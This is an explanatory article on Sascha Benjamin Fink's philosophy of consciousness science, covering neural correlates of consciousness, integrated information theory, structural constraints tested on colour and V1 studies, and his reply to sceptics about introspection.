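# Sascha Benjamin Fink on consciousness science, the dispute over integrated information theory, and machine consciousness

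## Who Fink is and what consciousness science tries to find

Sascha Benjamin Fink is a German philosopher who works on how scientists can study consciousness. He is director of research at the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR) at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. Before that he was junior professor of neurophilosophy, the part of philosophy that draws on brain research, at the University of Magdeburg. Electrodes and brain scanners record what neurons do, but only the person having an experience has direct access to what it is like. This makes it hard to find out which events in the brain come with which experiences.

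His question bears on two public disputes. In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter describing integrated information theory, a leading account of consciousness, as pseudoscience. Philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers also disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. Both disputes depend a good deal on what counts as evidence for consciousness, which Fink studies, although most of his papers on it are about brains.

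### From Mainz to Erlangen

Fink studied philosophy and art history, and also Japanese studies, biology and book studies, in Mainz, Tokyo and Florence, according to Otto-von-Guericke-Universität Magdeburg's profile, *PD Dr. Sascha Benjamin Fink*. He took his doctorate at the Institute of Cognitive Science in Osnabrück in 2015, with a dissertation on the foundations of a neuroscience of consciousness. Much of it concerns introspection, the observation of one's own mental states, and the role it should play in the search for the brain events that accompany experience. He was interested in how to test claims about these events before he finished the doctorate. A CV he wrote around 2012 lists a master's thesis on sceptical positions toward consciousness and a 2011 talk on what would falsify a claim to have found such a brain event.

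He joined Magdeburg's philosophy institute in 2013 and became junior professor there on 1 November 2016. He most likely moved to Erlangen in early 2024, because the University of Glasgow's *Funding Announcement* of 4 December 2023 lists him at Magdeburg, while PhilJobs' *Research Fellowship*, a job advertisement from 26 March 2024, lists him as PAIR's director of research.

The Glasgow announcement concerned SENSOR, a three-year German and British project on "sensory engineering", which means altering or guiding sensory experience to add new perceptual, illusory or hallucinatory elements. Examples include virtual reality, sensory prostheses and flickering light that makes people see patterns. The project team generalised the idea from "dream engineering", in which researchers change what sleepers dream by pressing on their limbs, playing them sounds or exposing them to smells. Engineered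 sensory experiences are philosophically interesting because they are partly perception and partly hallucination, so they challenge any theory that needs a sharp distinction between the two.

Fink also works on a project about pain and two about psychedelic therapy, one of which compares Germany with Taiwan. On his Erlangen page, FAU's *Dr. Sascha-Michael Benjamin Fink*, he describes his main current focus as the "epistemic risks" of engineered environments and tools, roughly the danger that a tool leaves its user with less knowledge or worse beliefs. He counts artificial intelligence, brain stimulation and psychedelic drugs among these tools.

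### Studying something private

In the Magdeburg profile, Fink says he aims to work out foundations that let researchers study experience even though it is private. People often claim that this privacy puts experience out of science's reach.

Researchers cannot measure an experience, so they measure something that usually goes with one, such as a spoken report or the press of a button, and look for brain activity that changes in step. In an early example from 1989, Nikos Logothetis and Jeffrey Schall showed monkeys motion in one direction in the left eye and in the opposite direction in the right. When the two eyes receive incompatible images, the animal sees one for a while and then the other, rather than a blend. Logothetis and Schall had trained the monkeys to signal which direction they saw, and recorded single neurons in the temporal lobe at the same time. Many cells followed the images,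 but some changed their firing along with the monkeys' signals while the images stayed the same, which makes those cells at least candidates for having something to do with the experience.

But the monkey's signal is behaviour, and it shows most directly that the animal could act on the information. Concluding that the animal also felt something takes a further inference. In the 1990s, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of a mental state, or what it is like to be in that state. Access consciousness is the availability of a state's contents for report, reasoning and action.

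Suppose you are reading in a kitchen when the refrigerator shuts off, and only then do you notice that it had been humming for the last half hour. Did you hear the hum during that time? Perhaps the hum was part of how the half hour felt, even though you couldn't report it or think about it. That would be phenomenal consciousness without access. Or perhaps you did not experience the hum at all, and your memory filled it in after the change drew your attention. Asking you earlier would not have settled the matter, because being asked would have made you attend to the hum.

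When a neural event happens in the laboratory and the subject reports nothing, it is hard to know whether the subject had no experience or had one without access to it. Fink (2024), in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, suggests that determining whether a given neural event comes with consciousness may be the hardest methodological challenge in the field, and cites the debate over access and phenomenal consciousness as an example.

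### What counts as a neural correlate

These experiments look for what is usually called a neural correlate of consciousness, or NCC. The search became a research programme with a 1990 article by Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Under the usual definition, which the philosopher David Chalmers gave in 2000, an NCC is a neural system whose states are minimally sufficient, under suitable conditions, for corresponding states of consciousness.

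In this definition, "sufficient" means that the experience occurs whenever the system is in the state. The state of your entire brain is presumably sufficient for whatever you are experiencing now, but that tells us little about consciousness, so "minimally" adds that no smaller part of the correlate is sufficient by itself. The definition specifies suitable conditions because a patch of visual cortex that is sufficient inside a working brain might not be sufficient in a dish. Chalmers did not require the state to be necessary, so the human correlate of pain would still be a correlate even if an octopus felt pain through a quite different neural arrangement. In *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, Fink (2016) accepts that this is the field's working definition but argues that it may be unsatisfactory.

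Finding a correlate in this sense does not solve the mind-body problem. If a certain pattern of firing always comes with the taste of coffee, the pattern might be the taste, produce it, or merely accompany it. Fink calls correlation "metaphysically promiscuous" for this reason. Many researchers have found this appealing, because they could look for correlations while philosophers argued about what explains them. Crick and Koch wanted to set most of the philosophy aside for the moment, since "the time to start the scientific attack is now".

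They have not agreed on an answer. Some researchers hold that every NCC involves the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Others think what matters is recurrent processing, wherever in the brain it happens. In recurrent processing, later stages of the brain's processing feed signals back to earlier ones. Fink's 2024 paper treats most neuroscientific theories of consciousness as committed to some hypothesis of this kind about the correlate.

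### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues, starts from features that Tononi thinks every experience must have. Its proponents then try to work out what a physical system would have to be like to account for those features, instead of collecting brain data and generalising. In the 2024 paper, Fink mentions the theory as an example of an approach motivated by reflection on experience, in contrast to the bottom-up approach he sets out there, in which hypotheses must be grounded in neural data.

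One of these features is unity. When you see a blue book, you have a single experience, not one of a colourless book and another of blue without a book. IIT therefore requires that the causal workings of a conscious physical system as a whole not reduce to those of its parts taken separately. Another feature is definiteness. An experience includes some things and leaves out others, so the theory requires the conscious system to have definite borders. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the most integration counts as conscious.

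The measure of integration is Φ (phi). Tononi's group has revised the mathematics several times, but the 2014 version gives the idea. Take a system in its present state and work out what that state implies about the system's possible past and future states. Now divide the system into two groups of elements and replace all influence from one group to the other with random noise. Work out the implications again and measure how far they have shifted. Do this for every possible cut. The cut that makes the least difference sets the value:

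$$\Phi = \min_{\text{cuts}} D(\text{intact system}, \text{cut system})$$

where *D* is the distance between the two sets of implications. If some cut makes no difference at all, Φ is zero and the "system" was never really one thing.

If a system has two elements, A and B, and A influences B but B does not influence A, then cutting the influence from B to A changes nothing, so Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for any network in which signals only travel forward, however large or sophisticated it is. If B also influences A, cutting either direction of influence can make a difference, and Φ can be above zero. IIT sets no minimum Φ for experience, so according to the theory, a tiny loop that meets its requirements has a tiny amount of consciousness. The 2014 paper gives the example of a light sensor with feedback, which it calls a minimally conscious photodiode.

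Conventional digital computers score low on Φ, which depends on how the parts of the physical hardware act on one another. A standard processor connects each switch to only a few neighbours and sends much of its traffic through narrow channels. IIT's proponents argue that such a machine consists of many small pieces with very little integration each, so the whole computer does not count as one conscious thing. A new program changes what the switches do but not how they are wired, so a computer running a perfect simulation of a human brain would get much the same result as one running a spreadsheet. A chip with the brain's feedback loops physically built into it might get a different result.

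IIT therefore conflicts with ordinary intuitions, since it implies that a trivial circuit has a little experience and a machine that talks has none. Those intuitions may be wrong, so the conflict alone is not an argument against the theory. A more practical worry is that nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. A system of *n* elements allows $2^n - 2$ one-way cuts between two groups. For 300 elements, about as many as a small worm has neurons, that is roughly $10^{90}$ cuts. Researchers who want to test the theory on people have to use substitutes for Φ or test the theory's other implications.

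### The journal

Fink has also influenced the field as an editor. With Wanja Wiese, then at Mainz, and Jennifer Windt of Monash University, he launched *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, a journal for work at the intersection of philosophy of mind, psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Daily Nous' *New Journal* (2019) listed the three as editors-in-chief and announced that the first issue, then still in review, would be on radical disruptions of self-consciousness.

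The journal charges neither readers nor authors, whereas many open-access journals charge authors. Its editors work unpaid, and the money for its other costs has come from a foundation and, since 2023, from the German Research Foundation (DFG). The DFG's grant description, *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences (PhiMiSci)*, lists Fink as an applicant. One aim of the grant is to find out whether a journal that relies on volunteers can last without large permanent funding.

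Several of its special issues follow his own interests. The one on neural correlates came out in two parts. Fink edited the first alone and introduced it in *A double anniversary for the neural correlates of consciousness* (2020) as marking thirty years of the research programme and twenty of the standard definition. In that issue, Colin Klein, Jakob Hohwy and Tim Bayne proposed that the field move from correlates to "difference makers", the factors that affect whether and how someone is conscious. Fink edited the second part, in 2021, with the philosopher Ying-Tung Lin. In *Progress and paradigms in the search for the neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink and Lin recalled an earlier verdict by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger that the science of consciousness did not yet have a paradigm, a framework that most of its researchers share. Twenty years later, they wrote, there were numerous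 theories but still none that qualified as a paradigm.

A later issue, which Fink edited with the philosopher Andrew Y. Lee, is about structuralism. Structuralists think the science of consciousness should study patterns in experience, such as how colour experiences vary in hue, saturation and brightness, how pains vary in strength, and how vision is sharp in the middle and vague at the edges. In their 2025 editorial, *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, Lee and Fink distinguish several versions of the view. Methodological structuralists think structure is all that scientific methods can tell us about experience, while ontic structuralists think structure is all there is to it. Fink's own version ties the structure of experience to structure in the brain. The issue also includes an article by an opponent, Miguel Á. Sebastián, which Philosophy and the Mind Sciences (2025) announced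 that November. He argues that structuralism clarifies how experienced qualities relate to one another but fails to explain what they share.

The journal's next relevant issue, on evaluating artificial consciousness, grew out of a workshop in Bochum in June 2025. Its editors are Wiese, François Kammerer and Christian de Weerd, who works at Fink's centre in Erlangen. Fink himself is not an editor. In *Final Call for Papers*, Wiese (2026) set a manuscript deadline of 15 January 2026 and estimated publication in the first quarter of 2027, so as of December 2026 the complete issue has not yet appeared. The invited contributors include Bayne, Jonathan Birch and Susan Schneider. Chalmers was still to be confirmed when the call went out.

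## How Fink thinks theories of consciousness should be tested

Most researchers still work with Chalmers's definition of an NCC. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2019) treats it as the clearest definition available. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* (2024) proposes a replacement, but still describes minimal sufficiency as the core of the existing concept. In 2016, Fink took Chalmers's definition literally and asked what researchers could do if they found everything that satisfied it. He concluded that they could do too little, for four reasons.

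### Four complaints and a replacement

The definition identifies the correlate with a system, and a system exists whether or not it is in any particular state. Fink's washing machine has a lingerie setting even though he has never used it. Similarly, your brain may contain a system that would give you the taste of jackfruit if it entered the right state, even if you never eat jackfruit. Taken literally, the definition implies that you have a neural correlate of an experience you never have. The system correlates instead with your ability to have the experience. An anaesthetist needs to know whether the patient feels pain now, and knowing that the patient has a system that can produce pain doesn't help. The problem is easy to fix by identifying the correlate with the state or event instead of the system.

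His second complaint, which is harder to deal with, is that failing to find a neural state sufficient for pain is not evidence that pain is absent. Finding the state is evidence of pain, but some other state might also be sufficient. Similarly, spitting on the street may be enough to get you fined, but you can also be fined for jaywalking. To rule pain out, you would have to check for every sufficient state. You could know your list was complete only if you knew what is necessary for pain, and the definition leaves necessity out. Anaesthetists and vets often want to rule pain out, so this limits how they could use the research.

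Fink also points out that researchers often speak of "the" NCC, as though each kind of experience had only one, but the definition allows any number. This seems the least damaging complaint, since researchers could just change how they talk.

The last complaint concerns crucial experiments, in which two hypotheses make opposite predictions, so a result that supports one counts against the other. Some researchers think recurrent processing makes neural activity conscious, and others think integrated information does. Both can be right if each group claims only to have found something sufficient for consciousness, just as Gouda and Stilton can each be enough for a cheese course. Finding consciousness without recurrent processing would not count against the claim that recurrent processing is sufficient.

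Fink wants to bring necessity back without ruling out that different neurons could produce the same experience. Brains lose cells and rewire after injury, so no particular firing of particular neurons should be necessary for pain. His solution is to separate token-NCCs from type-NCCs. A token-NCC is a single pairing of a neural event with an experience, such as what happened in your brain when you stubbed your toe this morning. A type-NCC is a general kind of neural event that comes with a kind of experience every time. Under the replacement, which he calls NCC2.0, the correlate of a type of experience *P* is a type of neural event *N* that meets two conditions:

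- Each individual event of type *N* is minimally sufficient for an individual experience of type *P*.
- All and only the events of type *N* share a bundle of features 𝔽, and the laws of nature make 𝔽 necessary for being a neural correlate of *P*.

The shared features are necessary, although no single event is. If researchers knew 𝔽 for pain and could not find it in a patient, they would have grounds to think the patient felt no pain. They could also use "the correlate" to mean the type, and two hypotheses that specified different features would compete.

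The new definition assumes that such a bundle exists, and Fink admits that it may not. Consciousness might depend partly on the body or the surroundings, or the shared features might be too complicated for anyone to find. He also allows that some experiences may have a non-neural basis, so the absence of 𝔽 would be stronger evidence of unconsciousness in an anaesthetised human than in a machine. Changing the definition also does not help researchers find out whether a given system is conscious.

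### Why only a general hypothesis can fail

The difference between tokens and types also explains what researchers can test. Suppose a laboratory has recorded 200 occasions on which someone saw red, together with what the person's brain was doing. A critic can object that the laboratory made the recordings badly, but nothing that happens on occasion 201 can make the first 200 pairings false. Occasion 201 can, however, test the hypothesis that every neural event with a certain feature comes with an experience of red. If the feature occurs without the experience, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

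In 2024, Fink described three stages in this work. Researchers collect token-NCCs, guess which shared features make them correlates, and check the guess against new cases. Token-NCCs will also share many irrelevant features, such as their distance from the left eye. Better candidates include an area's location in the nervous system, its connections and its role in processing. Fink prefers features that researchers can detect directly in neural data. When a theory starts from something else, as IIT does, its defenders can blame a failed test on the translation into neural terms.

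The 2024 paper is less demanding than the 2016 one because all four of its tests are sufficiency tests, which start from neural data and predict something about consciousness. They can undermine the claim that a feature is sufficient for an experience, but they can't show that the feature is necessary, which is the requirement Fink had added to Chalmers's account.

### Matching the structure of experience

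A neural event can reliably accompany an experience without being its basis in the brain. For example, it might happen just before the experience or share a cause with it. In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* (2021), Fink and his Magdeburg colleagues Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre propose a way to separate such merely statistical correlates from the NCC proper.

They start from the fact that experiences resemble one another to different degrees. Red looks more like orange than like green, and parmesan smells more like vomit than like mint. Psychologists can map these relations by asking people to match stimuli or tell them apart, then placing similar experiences close together in a space. For colours of equal brightness and intensity, the map is roughly a circle of hues.

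The structural similarity constraint requires the NCC proper of a group of experiences to preserve this arrangement. If red is closer to orange than to green in experience, the neural pattern for red should be closer in some respect to the pattern for orange than to the one for green. The neurons needn't be red, or even near one another. What has to match is the relations. Mathematically, the authors expect a mapping *h* from neural states to experiences such that whenever a neural relation *R* holds, the corresponding relation *S* holds among the experiences:

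$$R(n_1, \dots, n_k) \Rightarrow S(h(n_1), \dots, h(n_k))$$

Several neural states can map onto the same experience, which allows for rewiring, but every experience must correspond to at least one neural state. The brain can also have a lot of structure that corresponds to nothing in experience.

The constraint belongs to a larger view, neurophenomenal structuralism. On this view, an experience of a particular red is the experience it is because of its relations to all other colour experiences, and those relations map onto relations in the brain. Believers in "qualia", by contrast, think that red has a felt quality of its own, which it would keep if no other colour existed. If structuralism is right, people with red-green colour blindness experience every colour, including blue, differently from other people, because their whole colour space has a different shape. It would also follow that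 researchers can't look for the neural correlate of one shade by itself, but first have to map the range of colours that each person can experience.

People who accept qualia can also use the constraint. Someone who thinks red has an intrinsic feel can still agree that its place in the colour space identifies it.

### The colour example

To show how the constraint could work, Fink and colleagues reinterpret an experiment from Brouwer and Heeger's *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (2009). Five people with normal colour vision viewed eight hues in a brain scanner, each for 1.5 seconds. The hues were equally bright and equally spaced around a circle in a standard colour space, designed so that the distance between two colours would match how different they look. Meanwhile, the participants watched a stream of letters in the centre of the screen and pressed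 a button whenever a black K followed a white K, and nobody asked them about the colours.

Brouwer and Heeger first tested whether a computer program could use the activity in each visual area to identify which of the eight hues a person was looking at. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With everyone's data combined, the program was right 93% of the time for V1, the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Its accuracy was 73% for V4, a later area associated with colour, and 32% for MT+, an area associated with motion.

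They then compared the patterns for the eight hues by plotting them on a plane. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a large set of measurements varies most. In V4 the hues formed a nearly circular loop, with similar colours next to each other. VO1, an area just in front of V4, gave a similar loop with one hue out of place. In V1 the patterns for each hue were tightly bunched, but neighbouring bunches often belonged to colours that don't look alike. The plot for MT+ resembled noise.

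V1 indicated most accurately which hue was on the screen, but it did not arrange the hues as people experience them. Fink and colleagues conclude that V1 is probably a statistical correlate that processes colour before the experience, and that V4 is the best current candidate for the NCC proper of colour.

The contrast between V1 and V4 illustrates the constraint well, but the case for V4 is weaker than it sounds. Activity in VO1 has much the same structure as in V4. Brouwer and Heeger also found some components of V1's activity that put the hues in order, though these accounted for less than 2% of the variation, against about 11% for the pair they plotted. Whether an area has the structure of experience therefore depends partly on how much of its activity you ignore. Fink and colleagues say that MT+ does not process colour at all, while Brouwer and Heeger warn that poor decoding could result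 from noisy measurements or from an even mixture of colour-sensitive neurons. The hue circle came from a standard colour space, although Fink and colleagues argue that researchers should map each person's experiences individually.

Fink and colleagues point out that Brouwer and Heeger replicated the V4 result in 2013 with a different colour space. They also say researchers should use the constraint alongside others to compare candidates. It would help little with very simple experiences such as hunger and fullness, because almost any part of the brain might have a matching structure.

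### Four kinds of test

In the 2024 paper, Fink sorts sufficiency tests by what they predict. Each test starts from a hypothesis that certain neural features *F* are sufficient for consciousness or for a kind of experience.

| Test | Form of the prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which-Test | If an organism is capable of neural events with *F*, it is capable of conscious experience | Whether fish can feel pain |
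| When-Test | If its neural system is in a state with *F* at time *t*, it is conscious at *t* | Whether people are conscious in different stages of sleep |
| What-Test | If its neural system is in a state with *F* at *t*, it is conscious of *x* at *t* | What someone is dreaming about |
| How-Test | If its neural system is in a state with *F* at *t*, it is conscious at *t* (of *x*) in a certain way | How strongly someone sees a visual illusion |

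Fish have no cortex. If consciousness requires loops between the thalamus and the cortex, fish can't feel pain, but if local recurrent processing is enough, perhaps they can. Knowing whether fish feel pain would help decide between these hypotheses, but nobody can check directly. Researchers have calibrated the usual indicators of consciousness on healthy adult humans, and the less a creature resembles them, the less we can trust those indicators. Fink mentions artificial intelligence as another case for a Which-Test, and it has the same difficulty.

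When-Tests avoid this by studying creatures that we know can be conscious, usually adult humans. It can still be hard to tell when they are conscious. Researchers once took rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep to be the dreaming stage, because people woken from it reported the most dreams, but they later found good evidence of dreams in other stages too. Anaesthetic drugs often block movement and the formation of memories, so a patient who reports nothing afterwards may have felt something at the time.

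Fink's example of a What-Test is a 2013 study in which Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues trained a program on brain scans to predict what people would say they had dreamed about. To test a hypothesis about consciousness this way, you also need a theory of what gives a brain state its content and a theory of where the brain carries that content. If the prediction fails, you don't know which of the three is wrong. Some experiences may also have no clear content. For example, people who take psychedelics can sometimes draw the patterns they see without being able to say what the patterns represent.

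How-Tests use differences between people's brains to predict phenomenal character, or how an experience feels. Fink prefers them mainly because they avoid the problems above. The subjects are awake adults looking at clearly visible things, so nobody doubts that they are conscious, and the researchers don't need a theory of content. The tests also come closer to explaining something. Fink compares predicting that an experience will occur to predicting a baby from the dark line that appears on the belly in pregnancy. You can't predict the baby's hair colour from that line, and a How-Test is more like predicting the hair colour. It doesn't explain why there is any experience at all, a question Fink is happy to leave aside.

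A How-Test requires researchers to state beforehand which neural structure corresponds to which structure in experience, and why. So a program that learns to guess experiences from brain scans does not count as one.

### The size of the visual cortex

Fink's main examples of How-Tests use the surface area of V1, the primary visual cortex. Himmelberg, Kwak and colleagues (2024) report in *Covariation in the surface area of human primary visual cortex* that this area varies two- to threefold among healthy adults. V1 is laid out like a map of what the eyes see, so two points in view tend to produce activity further apart in a larger V1.

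Schwarzkopf, Song and Rees (2010), in *The surface area of human V1 predicts the subjective experience*, tested 30 people on two illusions of size. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two identical circles look different because one is surrounded by small circles and the other by large ones. In the Ponzo illusion, identical objects look different in size because the background gives an impression of depth. The researchers measured how much the real sizes had to differ to look equal, and used a scanner to measure the part of V1 that represents the centre of vision. People with a smaller V1 experienced both illusions more strongly. The next two visual areas, V2 and V3, showed only weak, statistically non-significant relationships. The researchers suggested that connections within the cortex may have a fixed reach, so that the surrounding circles have less influence when V1 is larger.

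The other example involves binocular rivalry, the switching between conflicting images that Logothetis and Schall used with their monkeys. The new image often spreads across the view like a wave. In 2015, Erhan Genç and colleagues predicted each person's wave speed from the size of their V1. According to Fink, signals travel at about the same speed in everyone, so they take longer to cross a larger V1, and the wave takes longer too.

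A follow-up to the Ebbinghaus experiment, Schwarzkopf and Rees's (2013) *Subjective Size Perception Depends on Central Visual Cortical Magnification in Human V1*, complicates the first result. Its 26 participants included 17 from the earlier study, so it was not an independent replication. This time, participants compared a plain circle with one surrounded by either small or large circles. People with a larger V1 tended to see the surrounded circle as smaller in both cases, with correlations of 0.43 for small surrounding circles and 0.41 for large ones. For the large ones, this is the opposite of what you'd expect if a larger V1 simply weakened the influence of the surroundings.

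Schwarzkopf and Rees also report a correlation of −0.48 between V1's area and an index of the classical illusion, which they say agrees with the 2010 finding. But they calculated the index by averaging a person's two effects and subtracting the result from the highest average in the group, so the negative correlation is mostly the two positive ones with the sign reversed. The classical illusion depends on the difference between the two effects, and Schwarzkopf and Rees acknowledge that taking it would remove the part that V1's area explains. The follow-up supports a link between V1 and how large things look, but I don't think it does much to confirm that a small V1 makes the classical illusion stronger.

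These studies also don't fit the form of a How-Test. A How-Test concerns a neural state at a particular time, but the area of V1 barely changes from one moment to the next. This area is a property of a system, and Fink's first complaint about Chalmers was that systems are the wrong thing to correlate with experiences. To connect area to experience, Fink needs a further claim about how activity spreads through V1, and these studies did not measure that spread.

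### Experience, judgement and unconscious structure

A critic could accept all the correlations and still deny that they concern experience. Participants in these studies press buttons to say which circle is larger, so perhaps V1 affects how people judge sizes rather than how the circles look. Schwarzkopf and Rees can rule out that people with a larger V1 were just better or worse at the task, because the ability to tell plain circles of different sizes apart had almost no correlation with V1's area (−0.02). They also asked for the larger circle in some runs and the smaller one in others, to counteract habits in how people answer. But a subtler bias in judgement could still produce the same answers. Fink replies that reports, eye movements and performance on a task are all indicators of an experience, and that researchers can make them more reliable by testing rested people with clear stimuli.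 This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, and how much it helps depends on how well people can report their experiences.

Fink maps the structure of experience directly onto the brain, but other structuralists disagree. Lyre, his co-author in 2021, proposed in 2022 that the mapping goes through perceptual content, which is what a perception represents. Hakwan Lau and colleagues give that role to the content of memory. Fink argues that these indirect views commit researchers in advance to every experience having content of the relevant kind, and add an assumption to every test. If all experiences do turn out to have content, a direct structuralist can accept that as a discovery.

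This makes the direct view the safer starting point, but its opponents can reasonably reply that the brain contains many structures, some of which could match a hue circle by accident. A theory of content or memory might explain why one of these structures matters for experience and the others don't.

I think the most serious objection is that unconscious processing has structure too. The brain still processes some images that flash by too quickly to be seen, and it still responds to visual stimuli under anaesthesia. If V4 arranged hues in a circle in either case, the structure would be there without the experience. The 2009 colour study can't settle this, because the participants were doing a letter task and never reported what they saw. Fink and colleagues allow that a structural correlate may determine only which experience someone has, while activity elsewhere, perhaps in the prefrontal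 cortex, enables them to have an experience at all.

On that picture, structuralism needs another theory to say what makes a state conscious. Fink and his co-authors stated in 2021 that the structural constraint does not identify a general mechanism for all consciousness. Fink and Kob took up the problem in a 2023 book chapter, *Can structuralist theories be general theories of consciousness?* In 2024, Fink concedes that How-Tests may be limited because they mostly concern differences between experiences, not the difference between being conscious and unconscious. He refers readers to the 2023 chapter on this point.

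## How far reports of experience can be trusted

Fink's How-Tests compare brain data with what people report or indicate about their experience. People rely on introspection to describe their current experience, and some philosophers doubt its reliability. If people often misdescribe their experience, researchers could match brain structure to an inaccurate description.

Eric Schwitzgebel, the best-known sceptic, thinks most people are poor at introspecting even their current experience. Bayne (2015) explains in *Introspective Insecurity* that Schwitzgebel first challenges introspection on particular topics, then builds up to doubting it in general.

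### When careful observers disagree

Philosophers who carefully examine their own minds disagree about whether there is something it is like to have a thought, apart from the words, images and feelings that come with it. When you realise that you left your keys at work, for example, you may hear the words in your head, picture the keys on the desk and feel annoyed. Some philosophers find that the thought itself adds something to this experience, while others find nothing more.

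When two philosophers disagree about experience, there is no obvious way to find out which one is wrong, because nobody can look at another person's experience the way a witness can look again at a car to check its colour. Sceptics conclude that introspection is worthless as evidence, because it gives careful people opposite answers and no way to choose between them.

Bayne and Maja Spener wrote about these disputes in 2010, but Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, says that rejecting introspection entirely isn't credible. Uriah Kriegel (2013) compares the study of consciousness to zoology. Zoologists can learn about zebras from their traces, but it would be silly to ignore observations of the zebras themselves. The comparison assumes that introspection is a way of observing experience, and a sceptic can reply that zoologists who kept disagreeing about whether zebras had stripes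 would need a better way to observe them. *Developing Dark Pessimism Towards the Justificatory Role of Introspective Reports* treats reports as measurements and concludes that their methodological problems will keep them from settling the field's long-standing debates.

### Both sides may be right

Fink replies to the sceptics in *Introspective disputes deflated* (2018). Others had mainly replied either by looking for a way to resolve the disputes or by arguing that disputes on some topics do not discredit introspection on all of them. Fink finds both replies unsatisfactory and argues that there are no genuine introspective disputes.

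In the usual form of an introspective dispute, one person makes a claim based on introspection, and another, also introspecting, claims the opposite or something that implies it. Mölder (2020), in *What Kinds of Disagreement Are Introspective Disputes?*, describes this form as highly idealised. The sceptic needs the two claims to contradict each other, since otherwise neither person has to be wrong.

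But each person can introspect only their own experience. If I say my house has a cellar and you say yours doesn't, we haven't contradicted each other. Fink calls this line of thought the argument from ownership. He also offers an argument from introspection's kinship with perception. Two people looking out of different windows may describe different views without either having bad eyesight, and if introspection resembles perception, we should expect the same of people looking into different minds. On either argument, what looks like a dispute may be a sign that people's experiences vary. Such debates could arise even if introspection were perfect. (The argument presumes that both speakers have experiences to describe, which nobody can take for granted with a chatbot.)

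One case Fink discusses elsewhere is the feeling of being someone. David Hume looked for a self in his experience and reported that he never found one, and the philosopher Owen Flanagan also denies that there is such a feeling. Most people would say that being themselves does feel like something. If Fink's reply is right, Hume may have lacked a feeling that others have. Hume himself allowed, perhaps ironically, that someone else might find a self. It would be a mistake to generalise, whether Hume's followers say that nobody has the feeling or their opponents say that everybody does.

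To tell variation from error, researchers need evidence besides the two reports. For example, the link between the size of V1 and the strength of the Ebbinghaus illusion gives some reason to think that the circles really do look different to different people. For Hume's case, there is no candidate measurement that could provide such evidence.

People with aphantasia, who say they can't form mental images, present the same difficulty. They may have no images, or they may have them and fail to notice. In a 2025 paper, Block, Matthias Michel, Jorge Morales and Hakwan Lau liken the condition to blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they can't see. The comparison suggests a third possibility, that the brains of people with aphantasia produce imagery they never experience.

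Variation cannot explain some cases. If you hold up your thumb and focus on the wall behind it, you will see two thumbs. Much of what you aren't focusing on is always doubled like this, yet most people believe they see one of everything. Fink uses this example to show that we project our beliefs about the world onto our experience. People are wrong here about their own experience, and we can see the mistake without anyone else disagreeing with them.

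Other disagreements probably have several causes. *Cognitive Phenomenology*, a post on the philosophy blog Brains, says that philosophers in the dispute about thinking may differ in their experiences, terminology and biases, but it attributes much of the disagreement to limits on how introspection works.

Fink's reply therefore works best against the sceptics' inference that reports are unreliable because they disagree. It doesn't show that any particular report is accurate. And if experiences vary this much, a report is evidence only about the person who gave it, so researchers need a separate reason to extend it to anyone else.

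### How precise an experience is

Even when people agree about what they experience, it can be hard to tell whether the experience itself is vague or only their grasp of it. Fink encountered this problem in a 2015 exchange with Block about representationism.

Representationists think that how an experience feels depends on what it represents, which is its content. Fink illustrates the difference between feel and content with a foul smell in a lift. You know exactly how it smells, but you have no idea whether it comes from a forgotten cheese sandwich, the wiring or a colleague. The exchange concerns ground representationism, a version of the view on which every feature of how an experience feels must be explained by a matching feature of its content. On this view, if a gap seems to grow, this must be because the experience represents a growing gap, not because some unrelated part of its content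 has changed.

Block (2015), in *The puzzle of perceptual precision*, argues against this view with experiments on attention. In one, Marisa Carrasco and colleagues showed people two striped patches, one on each side of a dot. When the left patch has a contrast of, say, 22% and the right one 28%, the two look the same to people who look at the dot but attend to the left patch. Asked to pick the patch with more contrast, they do no better than chance. If they attend to the right patch instead, the difference looks exaggerated.

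Fink, in *Phenomenal Precision and Some Possible Pitfalls*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Moving your attention shouldn't turn accurate perception into an illusion. So when the patches look alike, the content of the experience must be loose enough to be true of both, which means it covers at least the range from 22% to 28%.
2. When you look straight at a patch and attend to it, the content is much tighter, within about one percentage point of the real contrast. The precision of the representation has changed.
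3. But a patch you attend to can look exactly like one you don't. If that holds for every degree of contrast, the same range of appearances is available with and without attention, and the precision of how each patch looks has not changed.
4. So the precision of the representation does not account for the precision of the experience, and ground representationism is false.

The third step assumes that attending to something doesn't have a look of its own. Fink admits that if this assumption is wrong, his reconstruction fails, and he thinks Block's argument would fail too.

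Fink's main worry is what "phenomenal precision", the precision of how something feels, could be. In Block's example, experiencing a colour as red is less precise than experiencing it as crimson. Fink shows the reader a dark red patch and names its exact shade cayenne66. You presumably experience the patch both as red and as cayenne66. If both count, one experience has two precisions, which Fink finds contradictory. If only the most specific shade counts, every colour experience is as precise as it can be, so the notion cannot distinguish one from another. A representationist could then say that this fixed precision depends on there being some representational precision, whatever its exact value.

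To let precision vary, Block would have to accept that you can experience something as red without experiencing it as any particular shade. Fink thought this would undermine an argument Block had made elsewhere. In George Sperling's experiments from 1960, people briefly saw a grid of letters, such as three rows of four. They said they had seen all or almost all of the letters but could name only three or four. If a tone indicated one row after the letters had gone, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. Block concluded that they had experienced nearly all the specific letters but had access to only a few. His opponents say that people experienced only "some letters", while their brains held the specific shapes unconsciously. Fink argued that if experience can be that unspecific, the opponents can explain the results this way.

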